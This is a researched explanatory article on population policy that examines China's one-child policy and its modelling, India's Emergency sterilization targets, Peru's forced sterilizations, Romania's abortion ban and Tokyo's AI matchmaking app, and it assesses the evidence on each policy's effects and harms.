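The team estimated that fertility in 1978 was 2.3 children per woman. At that rate, each generation would be only about 5 percent larger than the last, yet the population would more than double. Most of the growth would come from the large number of young people who had not yet had children.

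### What the team assumed

The equation is standard and researchers still build on it, but it cannot be used to determine how many people a country should have. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) reports that Song's team claimed China's best population around 2080 was 700 million or less, about 30 percent below its size when they made the claim. Only a fertility rate near one child per woman would bring the population down that far. If the team had chosen 1.5 billion instead, the same projections would have supported two children per woman.

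They also treated fertility as something the government could set. Unlike controlling a missile, limiting births required the cooperation of hundreds of millions of people, many of whom wanted more children. Dessalles and Chou (2020), in *Population dynamics and control with imposed interbirth refractory periods*, point out that this kind of analysis leaves out the difficulty of enforcement and the ways people react to a policy.

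Some of the quantities that the team had held constant then changed, either because of the policy or alongside it. Parents who could have only one child often made sure that it was a boy, so f fell. After a new marriage law in 1980 made it easier to marry young, the average age at first marriage dropped by about two years, which changed h and contributed to a rise in births in 1981 and 1982. Death rates also fell, so the population was larger at any given fertility rate than the team had projected.

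The equation had no term for the harm a birth limit would do to the people under it. A forced abortion, or an old couple with no son to support them, made no difference to the total. As long as the projected population stayed above 700 million, a lower fertility rate always scored better.

The model did include ageing. P(x, t) gives the number of people of each age in each future year, so anyone who ran the program could have seen how many would be old. Olsder's group had made the age profile their goal, but Song's team chose a target for the total population.

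### Did the model cause the policy?

Li presented the projections at a conference in Chengdu in December 1979. In January 1980 the team published them in an economics journal with a call for a one-child policy. They sent the article to Qian Xuesen, China's leading scientist and Song's patron, who recommended it to the head of the birth planning administration. In February the leadership set a population target of 1.2 billion for 2000, and in March the *People's Daily* printed the team's results. In April a commission of politicians and specialists concluded that China needed a one-child policy to reach Deng's target for income per head. The policy became official in September, when newspapers printed an open letter explaining it.

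Bacaër takes this sequence from Greenhalgh, whose research is the main source for Song's role. Greenhalgh (2003), in *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One-Child Policy*, argues that the core ideas came from Western science, above all from the Club of Rome. Song's group presented two political judgements as objective facts: that China faced a population crisis and that one child per couple was the only solution. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), Greenhalgh calls Song the scientific architect of the policy and credits him with persuading China's leaders that there was no alternative.

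Song had a receptive audience. China's leaders trusted him as a member of the defence establishment, and his computer projections impressed people at key meetings, according to Marketplace (2010). The country also had a renewed faith in evidence and an openness to the West after the Cultural Revolution, according to a review of Greenhalgh's book in *Science*, quoted in UCI School of Social Sciences' *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010).

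But Whyte, Wang and Cai note that the leadership was already considering a one-child limit in 1978, before Song's team had any projections. Chen Muhua, the official in charge of tightening the birth programme, pushed for the limit. They assume she had strong support from leaders such as Deng, though they say the record of the decision is still unclear. The government had been setting national targets for population growth since 1971. White (2016), in *China's Population Policy In Historical Context*, writes that officials were pressing young urban couples to have only one child by the mid-1970s. On this view, the projections gave a scientific-sounding justification for a policy the leaders already wanted.

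The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because considering a one-child limit is different from deciding to impose it on nearly everyone. Bacaër writes that most leaders agreed on stricter birth control but were hesitating over how strict it should be. The projections probably mattered most to that decision, because they made a two-child limit look inadequate and came from someone with far more prestige than the demographers who proposed alternatives. Nobody can test whether the leaders would have made the same choice without the projections. Olsder believes they would have, but he learned of Song's role only decades later.

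The commission overestimated how much depended on the population target. China had about 1.264 billion people in 2000, over the limit of 1.2 billion, but income per head had still risen from about $200 in 1980 to about $1,000. That met Deng's original goal and exceeded the $800 he had later lowered it to.

### Two children, further apart

The main alternative came from Liang Zhongtang, who proposed in 1979 that couples should marry late and have up to two children, several years apart. Later births slow population growth even if families stay the same size. If women have their children at 30 on average instead of 24, there are four generations in 120 years instead of five. Song's projections could not show this effect because his team varied only the number of children and kept mothers' ages at childbirth as they were in 1978.

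In 1985, John Bongaarts and Greenhalgh calculated that Liang's plan could have kept the population below 1.2 billion in 2000. Whyte (2015), in *The True History of China's Disastrous One-Child Policy*, concludes from this study that there was no compelling reason to go from two children to one. This is a strong objection because Liang's plan could have met the government's own target by less drastic means.

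In *Modelling the impact of birth control policies on China's population and age*, Wang, Dessalles and Chou (2022) went further and removed the limit on the number of children. They extended the McKendrick equation to track the time since each mother last gave birth, and required a minimum gap before her next child. At China's 1981 birth and death rates, the population would eventually shrink if the gap was longer than about 39 months. In the version by Dessalles and Chou, which used different assumptions about births, 20 months was enough. Such a large difference is a reason not to rely on either figure. They also found that a gap would reduce the population less if women had another child as soon as the rules allowed it.

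The government did let a few places try Liang's plan. In Yicheng, a county in Shanxi province, couples could have two children if they married late and waited between births. Critics of the one-child policy used the county as evidence that a looser limit could produce even lower fertility. But Yan Wei and Li Zhang, who interviewed people there, found that officials had used a great deal of coercion to enforce the two-child limit. Yicheng's birth rate had also been below the provincial average since the 1940s, long before birth limits began, and it rose above the average after 2000.

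A two-child limit did not lead to runaway population growth in Yicheng county, but this one case doesn't establish how much of the county's low fertility came from the rule, or whether people would have kept to two children voluntarily.

### How officials enforced the limit

Officials had learned to enforce birth limits before 1980. The "later, longer, fewer" campaign of the 1970s required women to wait until at least 25 to marry in the cities and 23 in the countryside, and couples to leave at least four years between births. Urban couples could have up to two children and rural couples up to three. Birth planning workers recorded each woman's children, contraception and menstrual periods to detect unauthorized pregnancies early. Some factories had quotas for births as well as for production. If parents exceeded the limit, their child could be denied household registration, which was needed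 for ration coupons and school.

The one-child policy also required every couple to get a birth permit before having a child. Women had regular gynaecological examinations, monthly or quarterly in the cities, and doctors pressed those with an unauthorized pregnancy to have an abortion immediately. An urban couple who defied the rules could lose their jobs and housing.

Enforcement was harder in the countryside. Daughters usually joined their husbands' families, so a couple without a son might have nobody to support them in old age. White describes officials who destroyed families' houses, held their parents in custody, or berated pregnant women in meeting after meeting until they gave in. In the worst cases, officials forced women onto trucks and took them away for abortions or sterilization. Villagers hid until the baby was born, bribed officials, and sometimes attacked or killed them. Some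 parents killed newborn girls so that they could try again for a boy.

The worst year was 1983, after the government launched a drive to eliminate third and later births. Medical teams performed 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilizations and inserted 17.8 million IUDs, almost 53 million procedures in all, up from about 31 million in 1979. To meet their quotas, local officials sterilized many women who had long had all the children they wanted and were already using contraception reliably. These operations counted fully towards the quota but prevented few births, if any.

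In 1984 the leadership relaxed the policy by letting most rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl. The government had never held ethnic minorities, about 10 percent of the population, to one child. Together these exceptions made the average limit nationwide about 1.5 children per couple.

The government then put more pressure on officials by strictly enforcing a rule, from 1991, that those who missed the birth target could lose a promotion or even their job, however well the local economy was doing. Fines for extra children rose to two or three times the average annual salary in many provinces, and parents often paid them off over 7 or 14 years. Goodkind (2017), in *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions*, adds that the authorities began to punish people who adopted these extra children. Some parents therefore abandoned babies, usually girls, whom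 they might otherwise have given to another family.

The rule also made the birth figures less reliable. Those figures decided local officials' careers, and Goodhart's law predicts that a measure becomes less reliable once it is used as a target. Officials often found it easier to report false numbers than to fight with their neighbours, and parents also had reasons to hide a child. When a 1995 survey put the total fertility rate at 1.4, many Chinese demographers did not believe it.

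That year the family planning authorities banned seven common abuses, including beating or detaining people, destroying their homes and punishing their relatives or neighbours. Some local officials kept using these methods for years.

### Did the policy prevent 400 million births?

Chinese officials have claimed that the policy prevented 400 million births, and others have repeated the figure. In 2014 *The Economist* ranked it fourth among the measures that had done most to limit greenhouse gas emissions. Whyte, Wang and Cai call the claim of 400 million prevented births "entirely bogus".

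The claim that the one-child policy prevented 400 million births has been traced to a study that China's birth planning commission sponsored in the late 1990s. The study used the crude birth rate, the number of births per 1,000 people each year, which had fallen slowly from 37 in 1950 to about 33 in 1970. The researchers extended that trend in a straight line and estimated that without birth planning the rate would have been 28.4 in 1998. The actual rate was much lower. They added up the gap for every year from 1970 to 1998 and concluded that birth planning had prevented 338 million births. Officials later raised this figure to 400 million and moved the starting date to 1980, which credited the whole amount to the one-child policy.

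A straight line is a poor estimate of China's birth rate without birth limits, because birth rates were falling in much of the world. Whyte, Wang and Cai compared China with 16 countries, including Brazil, South Korea and Thailand, that had similar birth rates in 1970 and no mandatory limits. By 1998 these countries averaged about 22 births per 1,000 people, and the official study had assumed a rate 29 percent higher.

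Most of the fall in fertility also came before the one-child policy. The total fertility rate dropped from nearly six in 1970 to about 2.7 or 2.8 at the end of the decade, which was at least 70 percent of the total decline up to 2015. It then fluctuated for most of the 1980s, despite the sterilization drive, and began to fall steadily again only towards the end of that decade. Whyte, Wang and Cai attribute most of the fall in the 1970s to coercion and most of the later fall to economic development, since people tend to have fewer children as they become richer, better educated and more urban.

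### Goodkind's reply

Goodkind noticed that these critics had never used their 16 countries to calculate an alternative population for China. He projected China's population forward from 1970 using the 16 countries' average fertility path, and got 520 million more people in 2015 than China actually had. With Vietnam's fertility instead, the difference was 360 million.

Goodkind's totals are so large partly because they include the children that girls who were never born would have had. By 2012, by his account, these children made up most of the births China was avoiding each year. The totals will therefore continue to grow long after the policy has ended.

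He then divided the 520 million between the two campaigns. By 1980, the 1970s campaign had left China with 73 million fewer young children than it would have had on the 16-country path. He calculated that, with China's later birth and death rates, those missing children and their descendants would have numbered about 120 million in 2015. He attributed the remaining 400 million to the one-child era, which matches the official claim.

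This last step is the weakest. On the 16-country path, women were having 4.6 children in 1980 and 3.4 in 1990, when Chinese women were having about 2.2. The subtraction attributes the whole difference to the one-child policy, even though the 1970s campaign had already brought Chinese fertility far below that path. The path is a fair estimate of what would have happened if China had stopped limiting births in 1980. Measuring what the one-child rule added requires a comparison with what would have happened if the government had kept the earlier limits.

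Goodkind replies that those limits would have stopped working. The end of collective farming had weakened officials' control over villagers, and couples wanted to make up for births they had postponed, so he thinks fertility would have risen above three births per woman. Some rebound is plausible, but the full 400 million is right only if fertility would have returned almost to the level of countries with no limits, even while China was still enforcing some.

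Goodkind has a better argument about the 1990s. Fertility fell from about 2.2 births per woman in 1990 to about 1.6 in 2000, mostly by the middle of the decade. The government had just increased its fines, and China was still poor. Its income per head was about $2,900, adjusted for prices, when fertility reached 1.5, compared with more than $27,000 when Taiwan reached the same rate. Vietnam had a similar culture and political system and a two-child policy, but its fines were typically a few months' income instead of several years'. Its fertility levelled off at around two. Goodkind concludes that without the harsh penalties, most Chinese mothers would have had two children, on average about half a child more than they did.

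Both sides agree that the birth limits since 1970 made China's population much smaller, and that the official calculation overestimated how high birth rates would have been without them. They disagree about how fertility would have changed after 1980 without the one-child policy. According to Goodkind, some critics put the policy's effect at about 100 million births, a quarter of the official figure. The true effect may well lie between the two estimates, but no country resembled China closely enough to settle the question.

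The end of the policy also has not settled whether it worked. When the government relaxed the limit in 2013, few couples chose to have a second child. Critics of the policy could see this as proof that the limit no longer held births down, but Goodkind thinks two decades of heavy fines had changed how many children people wanted.

### From one child to three

In October 2015 the Communist Party announced that every couple could have two children. Officials predicted it would add more than 30 million people to the workforce by 2050, according to The China Story's *Population and the Economy*. In 2021 the government raised the limit to three, and Waning writes that no restrictions now remain.

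The population has become much older. At the end of 2025, 15.9 percent of people were 65 or over, almost as many as were 15 or under, according to the business news outlet Yicai in *中国人口出生率再次回落，新生男孩仍比女孩多* (2026). That year, 111.5 boys were born for every 100 girls, compared with a normal range of 103 to 107. The imbalance was greater in 2010, at almost 117 boys by Goodkind's figures. The policy was only part of the cause, because many parents already preferred sons. But couples who could have only one or two children had fewer chances to have a boy, and many used abortion to make sure of one.

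Births in China fell from 9.54 million in 2024 to 7.92 million in 2025, when 11.31 million people died, according to Global Times' *Nine provincial-level regions in China post birth rates above 7‰ in 2025* (2026). The population fell for the fourth year in a row, to 1.405 billion. That is still twice the 700 million that Song's team considered ideal, yet the government now treats the decline as a problem.

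Since 2025, China has paid parents 3,600 yuan a year, about $530, for each child under three, and made the last year of kindergarten free. By August 2026, more than 25 million young children had received that year's subsidy, Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports. The health minister, Lei Haichao, argues that about 8 million births a year will still give China a relatively ample workforce, according to China Daily's *Health minister* (2026).

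In October 2026 China's cabinet promised more help with taxes, housing and childcare to stabilize the number of births. But couples registered about 7.5 percent fewer marriages in the first half of the year than a year earlier, according to Reuters' *China aims to stabilise number of new births with policy support* (2026), so births may well fall further.

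## What happened when officials had to meet sterilization targets?

India began giving its states yearly family planning targets in the mid-1960s. Each state had to get a certain number of people to accept sterilization or an IUD, and it paid those who agreed. In 1976–77, after Indira Gandhi had declared a state of emergency and suspended many civil liberties, states carried out more than eight million sterilizations under the same system, and the use of force was widespread. *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations* (Pelras and Renk, 2022) describes the programme as almost unchanged, with the central government still setting each state's target and the states still running the programme. But the government now pressed its employees much harder to meet the targets.

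### From New Delhi to the states

Much of the pressure came from Sanjay Gandhi, the prime minister's younger son, who held no government office. In February 1976 he announced five goals for the country, including family planning, and toured the states to urge their chief ministers to carry out more sterilizations. In April the health minister, Karan Singh, announced a National Population Policy. Singh did not make sterilization compulsory nationwide, mainly because India lacked the medical staff and administration to enforce it. But he told the states they could pass their own compulsory sterilization laws if they had the facilities, according to Gemma Scott's *Gender and Power*.

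The Indian central government's target for the year from April 1976 was about 4.3 million sterilizations, 71 percent higher than the year before. The states reported 8.13 million. *Data on Sterilization* (2025), published by India's Ministry of Home Affairs, reprints these figures from the Shah Commission, which the next government set up to investigate abuses. Karnataka's count stops a month early, and the health ministry's yearbooks put the national total at about 8.3 million. In September 1976 alone, doctors sterilized 1.7 million people, as many as in an average year of the previous decade.

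| State or territory | Operations, 1975–76 | Target, 1976–77 | Operations, 1976–77 | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi | 22,510 | 29,000 | 138,517 | 478% |
| Haryana | 57,942 | 52,000 | 222,000 | 427% |
| Madhya Pradesh | 112,000 | 267,500 | 1,001,000 | 374% |
| Uttar Pradesh | 128,000 | 400,000 | 837,000 | 209% |
| Tamil Nadu | 270,691 | 500,000 | 569,756 | 114% |
| Kerala | 156,622 | 222,500 | 206,600 | 93% |
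| Jammu and Kashmir | 9,502 | 31,000 | 15,794 | 51% |
| All India | 2,624,755 | 4,255,500 | 8,132,209 | 191% |

Many officials went far beyond the targets they had to meet to avoid blame, because the government encouraged states to outdo each other. A Reuters dispatch at the time described the targets as "something of a national game". The central government wrote to congratulate states that had exceeded their targets and urge them to continue. *Coercive Policies and the Persistence of Violence* (Singh and Vincent, 2026) reports that the government also linked aid to each state's family planning results, and that district officers and police commissioners could win gold medals.

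A state that did well could also get a higher target the next year, because the government based targets on past results. Maharashtra performed 611,000 sterilizations in 1975–76, nearly twice its target of 318,300, and its target for the following year was 562,000.

The campaign was generally more intense near New Delhi. Davidson Gwatkin found in 1979 that the distance from New Delhi to a state's capital could explain two-thirds of the differences between states in how far they exceeded expectations. Sur (2021) notes in *Why is the Vaccination Rate Low in India?* that distance had not mattered before 1976. It probably began to matter because Sanjay Gandhi and his associates had more influence over nearby states.

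### From the states to the villages

State governments also set their own quotas, and officials passed the work down to districts and then to individual public employees. Targets can grow along the way even if nobody demands anything extreme. If the state, the district and the local office each add a fifth to the target they receive, to be safe, a national request for 100 operations becomes 173.

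Many public employees had weekly sterilization targets, often including teachers and health workers and, in some states, tax collectors and police officers. Those who missed their targets could lose their pay or their jobs. State governments could also withhold teachers' salaries and promotions until they met their quotas or were sterilized themselves. A government street sweeper in Delhi told the anthropologist Emma Tarlo that he "didn't have time to think" when officers said he could keep his job only if he was sterilized.

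Officials also pressured people to be sterilized by withholding things they needed. In August 1976 the deputy health minister told parliament that people who had too many children or refused sterilization could lose access to loans, housing, land, free medical treatment and help with school fees. Some officials stopped salaries or denied people ration cards, and others demanded a sterilization certificate before providing irrigation. Poor families could not easily do without these things, though the government called some of them privileges.

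India's sterilization program also paid people to have the operation. In Assam, tea plantations offered 150 rupees to someone with two surviving children, 100 to someone with three and 70 to someone with four or more. Unlike the targets, which counted every operation equally, this scale reflected how many births an operation might prevent, since parents of two were more likely to have another child.

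Officials resorted to open force in some places where people resisted. In the village of Uttawar, in Haryana, about 800 people refused to cooperate. Officials cut electricity to buildings in the area and invented firearms charges against some villagers. On 6 December police raided the village with rifles and tear gas, and took 180 people to family planning centres for vasectomies. One man told the Shah Commission he had pleaded that he had only one child, a daughter. The doctor at first refused to operate, then gave in to police pressure. The commission concluded that officials had planned the raid because the village would not submit.

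At each level, people could protect themselves by pressuring someone with less power. A district officer could threaten a teacher's salary, and the teacher could pressure a parent. The parent had nobody below to pressure and little chance of getting help from above while the government censored newspapers and jailed its opponents. Doctors might have stopped the worst cases, but one testified that officials regularly dismissed their objections.

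The Shah Commission received reports of 1,774 deaths linked to sterilization, or about one for every 6,000 operations over the two years. The true rate may be higher, because the count includes only deaths reported to the commission.

### Why was counting operations a poor proxy?

The campaign was supposed to reduce births, but sterilizing someone prevents a birth only if that person would otherwise have had another child. Suppose a teacher must bring in ten men. Ten 25-year-olds with two children each might have had another twenty children between them, while ten 60-year-olds would probably have had none. Either group would count as ten operations, and the older men would have less reason to refuse.

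The rules excluded unmarried people, people over 55 and parents with fewer than two children, but officials often ignored these rules. The Shah Commission received 548 complaints about the sterilization of unmarried people. After riots against the campaign in Muzaffarnagar, a town in Uttar Pradesh, the police rounded up more "volunteers", including two men over 75 and two boys under 18.

Haryana's government told its employees that they would not be exempt from sterilization just because their wives had IUDs or they used condoms. As in China's 1983 drive, a sterilization counted in full toward the target even if the couple already used contraception. India had previously promoted several methods of contraception so that couples could choose. Now officials concentrated on sterilization, the method that counted toward their targets.

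About three-quarters of the people sterilized were men. A man could go home on the day of his vasectomy, whereas a woman needed four days to a week in hospital after her operation, so officials could meet a target faster with vasectomies. Vasectomies were also safer, so in this respect the target benefited patients as well as officials.

Singh and Vincent used household surveys to compare districts where the campaign was more and less intense, and found no evidence that it lowered fertility. Couples without a son may have had slightly more children afterwards, though that result was not consistent. The comparison cannot measure how many births the campaign prevented nationwide, because doctors also sterilized people in the less affected districts. But if the campaign had mainly reached young couples who wanted more children, fertility should have fallen further in the more affected districts.

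The campaign may also have made contraception harder to promote. Before the Emergency, 74 percent of India's sterilizations were vasectomies. A 2015–16 national survey put the rate at 36 percent for female sterilization and 0.3 percent for male, according to Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations*. Later governments also chose to concentrate on women, so fear of vasectomy only partly explains the shift. Singh and Vincent found that female sterilization was also less common decades later in the districts where the campaign had been most intense.

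### Vaccination after the campaign

Tarlo's interviewees in Delhi remembered avoiding hospitals, schools and government offices in case someone there tried to sterilize them. In 1978, a year after the campaign ended, the same health ministry launched India's first national vaccination programme. Many of the health workers who advised parents to vaccinate their children had earlier pressed people to be sterilized.

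Pelras and Renk tested whether the campaign made parents less willing to use health services. For each state, they calculated how far sterilizations in 1976–77 exceeded the number the central government had considered achievable. They then compared children born after the campaign with their older siblings, which rules out differences between families that stay the same over time, such as religion. Parents may treat younger children differently anyway, so they checked whether the gap between siblings changed more in states with more excess sterilizations. They also compared younger and older children in the same village.

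Both comparisons gave similar results. If half of a state's sterilizations were excessive rather than none, children born afterwards were 34 percent less likely to receive the triple vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, and 17 percent less likely to receive any vaccine. Hospital births also fell, though that finding was less robust.

This measure of coercion varies only between states, so anything else that changed in the most coercive states in the late 1970s could distort the result. In the version they published in 2023, Pelras and Renk compared districts instead and again found a substantial decrease.

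The study had no direct measure of trust, but it found little sign that health services had got worse or that parents had come to value children differently. Vaccination fell more among families near rural hospitals, who were easier to reach during the campaign and more likely to see its effects. Voters in the most coercive states were also more likely to vote out the ruling party. A loss of trust is the most natural explanation for this pattern.

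Sur tested whether the damage lasted into the present. The 2015–16 survey recorded which vaccines children under five had received, and Sur compared this with how much each state had increased its sterilizations in 1976–77. Officials may have used more force in places where people already avoided health services, which could distort a simple comparison. Sur therefore used only the differences in sterilizations that could be predicted from a state capital's distance from New Delhi. Distance is the instrumental variable here, and the method gives the right answer only if distance affects vaccination today solely through the campaign.

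By this method, an average increase in sterilizations reduced the share of children with all their vaccines by 8.1 percentage points. Only 32.1 percent of children in the sample had all of them, so this is a large effect. Sur also checked that distance did not predict how many people states sterilized in 1975–76, before Sanjay Gandhi took charge, or how many women they sterilized during the campaign.

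These checks support the claim that closeness to Delhi exposed a state to the campaign, but they do not establish that distance is otherwise unrelated to vaccination. Kerala and Tamil Nadu are far from Delhi and have long had better health services than much of the northern plains, for reasons that go back well before 1976. Sur also estimates that an average increase in sterilizations raised the proportion of children who had died before age five by 2.7 percentage points, when the average was 4.5 percent. An effect that large, four decades after a campaign of less than a year, is hard to believe. The evidence that vaccination fell soon after the campaign is stronger than the evidence that the campaign explains low vaccination today.

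### Did the campaign lead to more violence?

Singh and Vincent examined whether the campaign also affected crime. Using crime records from 1972 to 2013, they compared districts where the share of sterilized couples had grown by more than the median during the campaign with districts where it had grown less. Crime trends in the two groups did not clearly differ before the campaign. Afterwards, violent crime in the more exposed districts was about 14.5 percent higher than expected from their earlier record. Murders were up 17 percent and reported rapes 33 percent, but property crimes did not rise comparably.

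The murder figure is more reliable, because the number of rapes in police records depends heavily on whether women report them. If policing or record-keeping had improved in general, other recorded crimes should have risen too. The difference in murders was still detectable until 2006, when many of the men who had been through the campaign were old. Most offenders were younger than the men the campaign had targeted.

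Singh and Vincent suggest that the campaign humiliated men and changed attitudes that their sons then learned. In surveys more than two decades later, people in the more exposed districts were more likely to accept violence against wives, and men were less satisfied with their lives. These findings fit the explanation but do not confirm it, because the campaign's intensity was not assigned at random and the records cover only about four years before it began. Other differences between the districts may have contributed, and this becomes more likely the longer an effect lasts.

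### Peru under Fujimori

Peru ran a smaller campaign twenty years later, under President Alberto Fujimori. Its national family planning programme began in 1996, and the health ministry set numerical targets for sterilization, as India had done. Most of the patients were women, many of them poor and from rural or Indigenous communities.

Surgeons in Peru performed more than 272,000 tubal ligations between 1996 and 2001, according to the Center for Reproductive Rights' *Seeking Justice for Women Forcibly Sterilized in Peru*. In 59 percent of the medical records, evidence of informed consent was missing or incomplete. The organization estimates that almost 7,000 women were forcibly sterilized, while Jara (2026) writes in *Nueva batalla jurídica para romper impunidad de esterilizaciones forzadas en Perú* that more than 300,000 were sterilized without consent. No count can settle how many women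 were forced, because neither a missing consent form nor a signed one proves whether a woman was free to refuse.

One of the women was Celia Ramos, a 34-year-old mother of three who died in 1997 from complications of a tubal ligation she had not asked for. Her family's case reached the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, where a central question was how to judge an individual's consent when a policy puts pressure on her (Verfassungsblog's *Forced Sterilizations on Trial*, 2025). In March 2026 the court announced its judgment that Peru was responsible for her death. According to PILA's *Inter-American Court of Human Rights finds Peru responsible for death* (2026), the court found that health workers had pressured her. Jara reports that the court also barred Peru from using time limits or amnesties to avoid prosecuting those responsible.

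Peruvian prosecutors nevertheless closed their main investigation in October 2026. Their file ran to 6,100 pages, named 4,172 victims and covered 52 suspects. The prosecutors accepted that medical staff had systematically sterilized women without consent in 22 of the country's 24 departments, and that this was a crime against humanity. But a 2024 law allows time limits for such crimes committed before July 2002, as Amnesty International explains in *Peru* (2026). Fujimori's political movement had promoted the law.

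The victims' lawyers have asked the court to examine the closure. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which is separate from the court, has called on Peru to reverse the closure and repeal the law. The closure was not yet final in early December, according to *La CIDH pide revertir el archivo de las esterilizaciones forzadas* (Palomino, 2026).

Pelras and Renk cite a 2020 study by Battaglia and Pallarés, which found that Peru's wider programme reduced infant mortality and increased breastfeeding, but brought few such benefits to the Indigenous women who were sterilized. A 2025 study by León-Ciliotta and colleagues, which Singh and Vincent cite as a parallel to the research on India, found lasting effects on people's use of health care after the abuses became public. As in India, the women who most needed health services had the most reason to distrust them.

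### Did the targets cause the coercion?

India's experience suggests that targets alone do not lead officials to use force on a mass scale. States had worked towards targets for about ten years before the campaign without rounding up villagers on anything like this scale. In 1976–77 Kerala missed its target, and Jammu and Kashmir reached only half of its own. Haryana, where police raided Uttawar, could have met the central government's target with fewer operations than the year before, but it performed more than four times as many as the target required. Pressure from Delhi, rivalry between states and threats to people's pay explain this better than the target does.

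But that pressure would have been much harder to pass on without a numerical target. If Sanjay Gandhi had only told chief ministers to do more for family planning, they could have opened clinics or made speeches. With a count of operations, Delhi could rank the states, and district officers had a simple rule for deciding whose salary to stop. A forced operation counted as much toward an officer's target as a voluntary one, and was sometimes easier to get.

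Targets also did harm without mass force, as the IUD insertions by untrained workers in Maharashtra had shown before the Emergency.

A more recent Indian case suggests that it matters a lot whether people can object. In February 2020 an order allowed officials to suspend the pay of health workers who failed to meet their targets for male sterilization. Critics compared it to the Emergency, and the authorities soon withdrew it. In 1976 the same kind of penalty stayed in force for months while the government censored the press.

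Removing targets, as India eventually did, does not guarantee informed consent. *Rethinking Health System Accountability to Patients* (Woskie, 2022) analysed survey data on more than 180,000 sterilized women in India and found that uninformed consent was still widespread. Some women did not know that the operation was permanent. Of the factors it examined, those the health system could change, such as how and when it provided the operation, accounted for more than 70 percent of the variation in whether women knew this.

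Yet more than 95 percent of the women rated their care highly, whether or not anyone had told them enough to make an informed choice. So a health ministry that judged sterilization services by patient satisfaction instead of the number of operations would have missed most of the problem.

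## What happens when governments try to raise births, and where does AI come in?

India's government used sterilization targets to reduce births. Other governments have used force to increase them, most severely in Romania under Nicolae Ceaușescu, its communist leader from 1965 to 1989. Today most governments that want more births offer parents money and services instead, including China's since it gave up its birth limits. Tokyo's government also uses AI to help single people find a spouse.

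### Romania's Decree 770

In the mid-1960s Romanian women could get an abortion on request, and modern contraceptives were scarce. Doctors performed about four abortions for every live birth. The total fertility rate had fallen to 1.9 children per woman by 1966, and Ceaușescu wanted a larger workforce.

In October 1966 Romania's leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, issued Decree 770, which banned most abortions. A woman could still have one if she was over 45, already had four children, or had become pregnant through rape or incest. Doctors could also approve an abortion if the pregnancy endangered her life or the child was likely to inherit a serious disease. The state largely stopped importing contraceptives.

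Births rose from about 274,000 in 1966 to 528,000 in 1967, and the total fertility rate reached 3.7. But couples soon turned to withdrawal or smuggled contraceptives, and women found people who would perform illegal abortions. The total fertility rate was below 3 by 1970, and by 1983 the number of births per 1,000 people was back to about its 1966 level. The government then required five children instead of four for a legal abortion, sent doctors into workplaces to check women for pregnancy, and taxed childless adults over 25, but births recovered only slightly.

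The illegal abortions killed an estimated 10,000 women over the whole period. In 1989 about 170 women died for every 100,000 live births, the highest rate in Europe, and abortion caused more than four-fifths of those deaths. The new government legalized abortion within days of the revolution in December 1989. Maternal deaths fell by about half in a year, too fast for general improvements in health care to explain. *The Impact of Abortion on Crime and Crime-Related Behavior*, by Hjalmarsson, Mitrut and Pop-Eleches, reports that monthly births fell by about a third.

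About 100,000 children were in state institutions when the regime fell. Most had living parents, and many were badly neglected. The decree was one cause, and Ceaușescu's austerity in the 1980s, which left families unable to feed their children, was another. *The Impact of Legalized Abortion on Child Health Outcomes and Abandonment* used a census of institutionalized children to separate the effects of the two, and found that parents abandoned fewer children once abortion was legal. It found little change in children's health at birth, except that low birth weight became slightly more common.

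### How did the children fare?

*The Impact of an Abortion Ban on Socioeconomic Outcomes of Children* (Pop-Eleches, 2006) compared people born shortly before the ban began to affect births with people born shortly after. The later group stayed in school longer and had more success at work, which seems to suggest that the ban helped them.

This happened because the ban changed who had children. Educated women in cities had been the most likely to have abortions, so their share of births rose after the decree. Their children tend to do better at school under any policy. After Pop-Eleches adjusted for family background, the children born after the ban did worse than similar children born before it.

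A simplified example shows how both results can be true. Suppose that before the ban, 20 of every 100 babies are born to educated mothers. These children average 13 years of school and the others average 9, so the overall average is 9.8. After the ban, 40 of every 100 babies are born to educated mothers, and every child gets half a year less schooling than a similar child did before. The two group averages fall to 12.5 and 8.5 years, but the overall average rises to 10.1. A planner who watched only the overall average would conclude that the ban had improved education.

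Pop-Eleches could adjust only for family differences that the census recorded. Children born a few months apart also attended some of the same overcrowded schools, so the comparison may miss part of the harm.

Hjalmarsson and colleagues found that the ban increased the number of crimes these children later committed, but only because more children were born. The crime rate per person did not clearly change.

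The ban may also have lowered births in the next generation. Romanian censuses up to 2011 indicate that people whose mothers were subject to the ban had fewer children themselves, and their social background explains only about a third of the difference.

### Tokyo's matchmaking app

Few unmarried couples in Japan have children, so local governments hope to raise births by helping people marry. In September 2024 the Tokyo Metropolitan Government launched a matchmaking app called Tokyo Enmusubi. A survey had found that around 70 percent of people interested in marriage were not actively looking for a partner.

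Single adults can apply if they live, work or study in Tokyo. They must prove their identity and income, provide an official certificate that they are unmarried, sign a declaration that they are looking for marriage, and have an online interview with staff. When the app launched, the city charged 11,000 yen (about $76) for two years of use, partly to deter people who weren't serious, according to SoraNews24 (2024).

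Members answer about 100 questions on their values and other criteria, and the AI system uses the answers to select possible partners, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Dating App Created by Japanese Local Government*. The system also rates each pair's compatibility on a three-level scale. AFP's *Appy marriages* (2026) reports that one user told the government a high rating encourages people to meet someone they are unsure about. Members can ignore the suggestions, and staff are available to advise them.

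By the end of June 2026, about 36,000 people had applied to use the app and 16,000 were members. By the end of September, it had about 17,000 members and 337 couples had married, according to News On Japan's *Tokyo Spends Big on Matchmaking*. The 674 people in those couples equal roughly 4 percent of the membership. The app has recently led to about 25 marriages a month.

Births to Japanese nationals in Tokyo rose in 2025 for the first time in ten years, to 85,064, up 857 (1.02 percent) from 2024. Registered marriages rose by 3,040 to 79,481. Governor Yuriko Koike counts the rise in births among her proudest achievements, according to *Tokyo reverses baby bust with AI matchmaking and generous subsidies* (Sim, 2026).

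The app cannot have contributed much to this increase. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *データから見る東京の出生数・婚姻数* (2026), a factsheet defending the city's record, reports 214 marriages through the app by the end of April 2026. Even if all 214 couples had a baby in 2025, they would account for only a quarter of the 857 extra births, and many of them had probably not married by then. The recovery in marriages also began too early for the app to have caused it. Marriages in Tokyo rose by 6.5 percent in 2024, when the app was available for little more than three months.

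### Why is it too early to credit policy?

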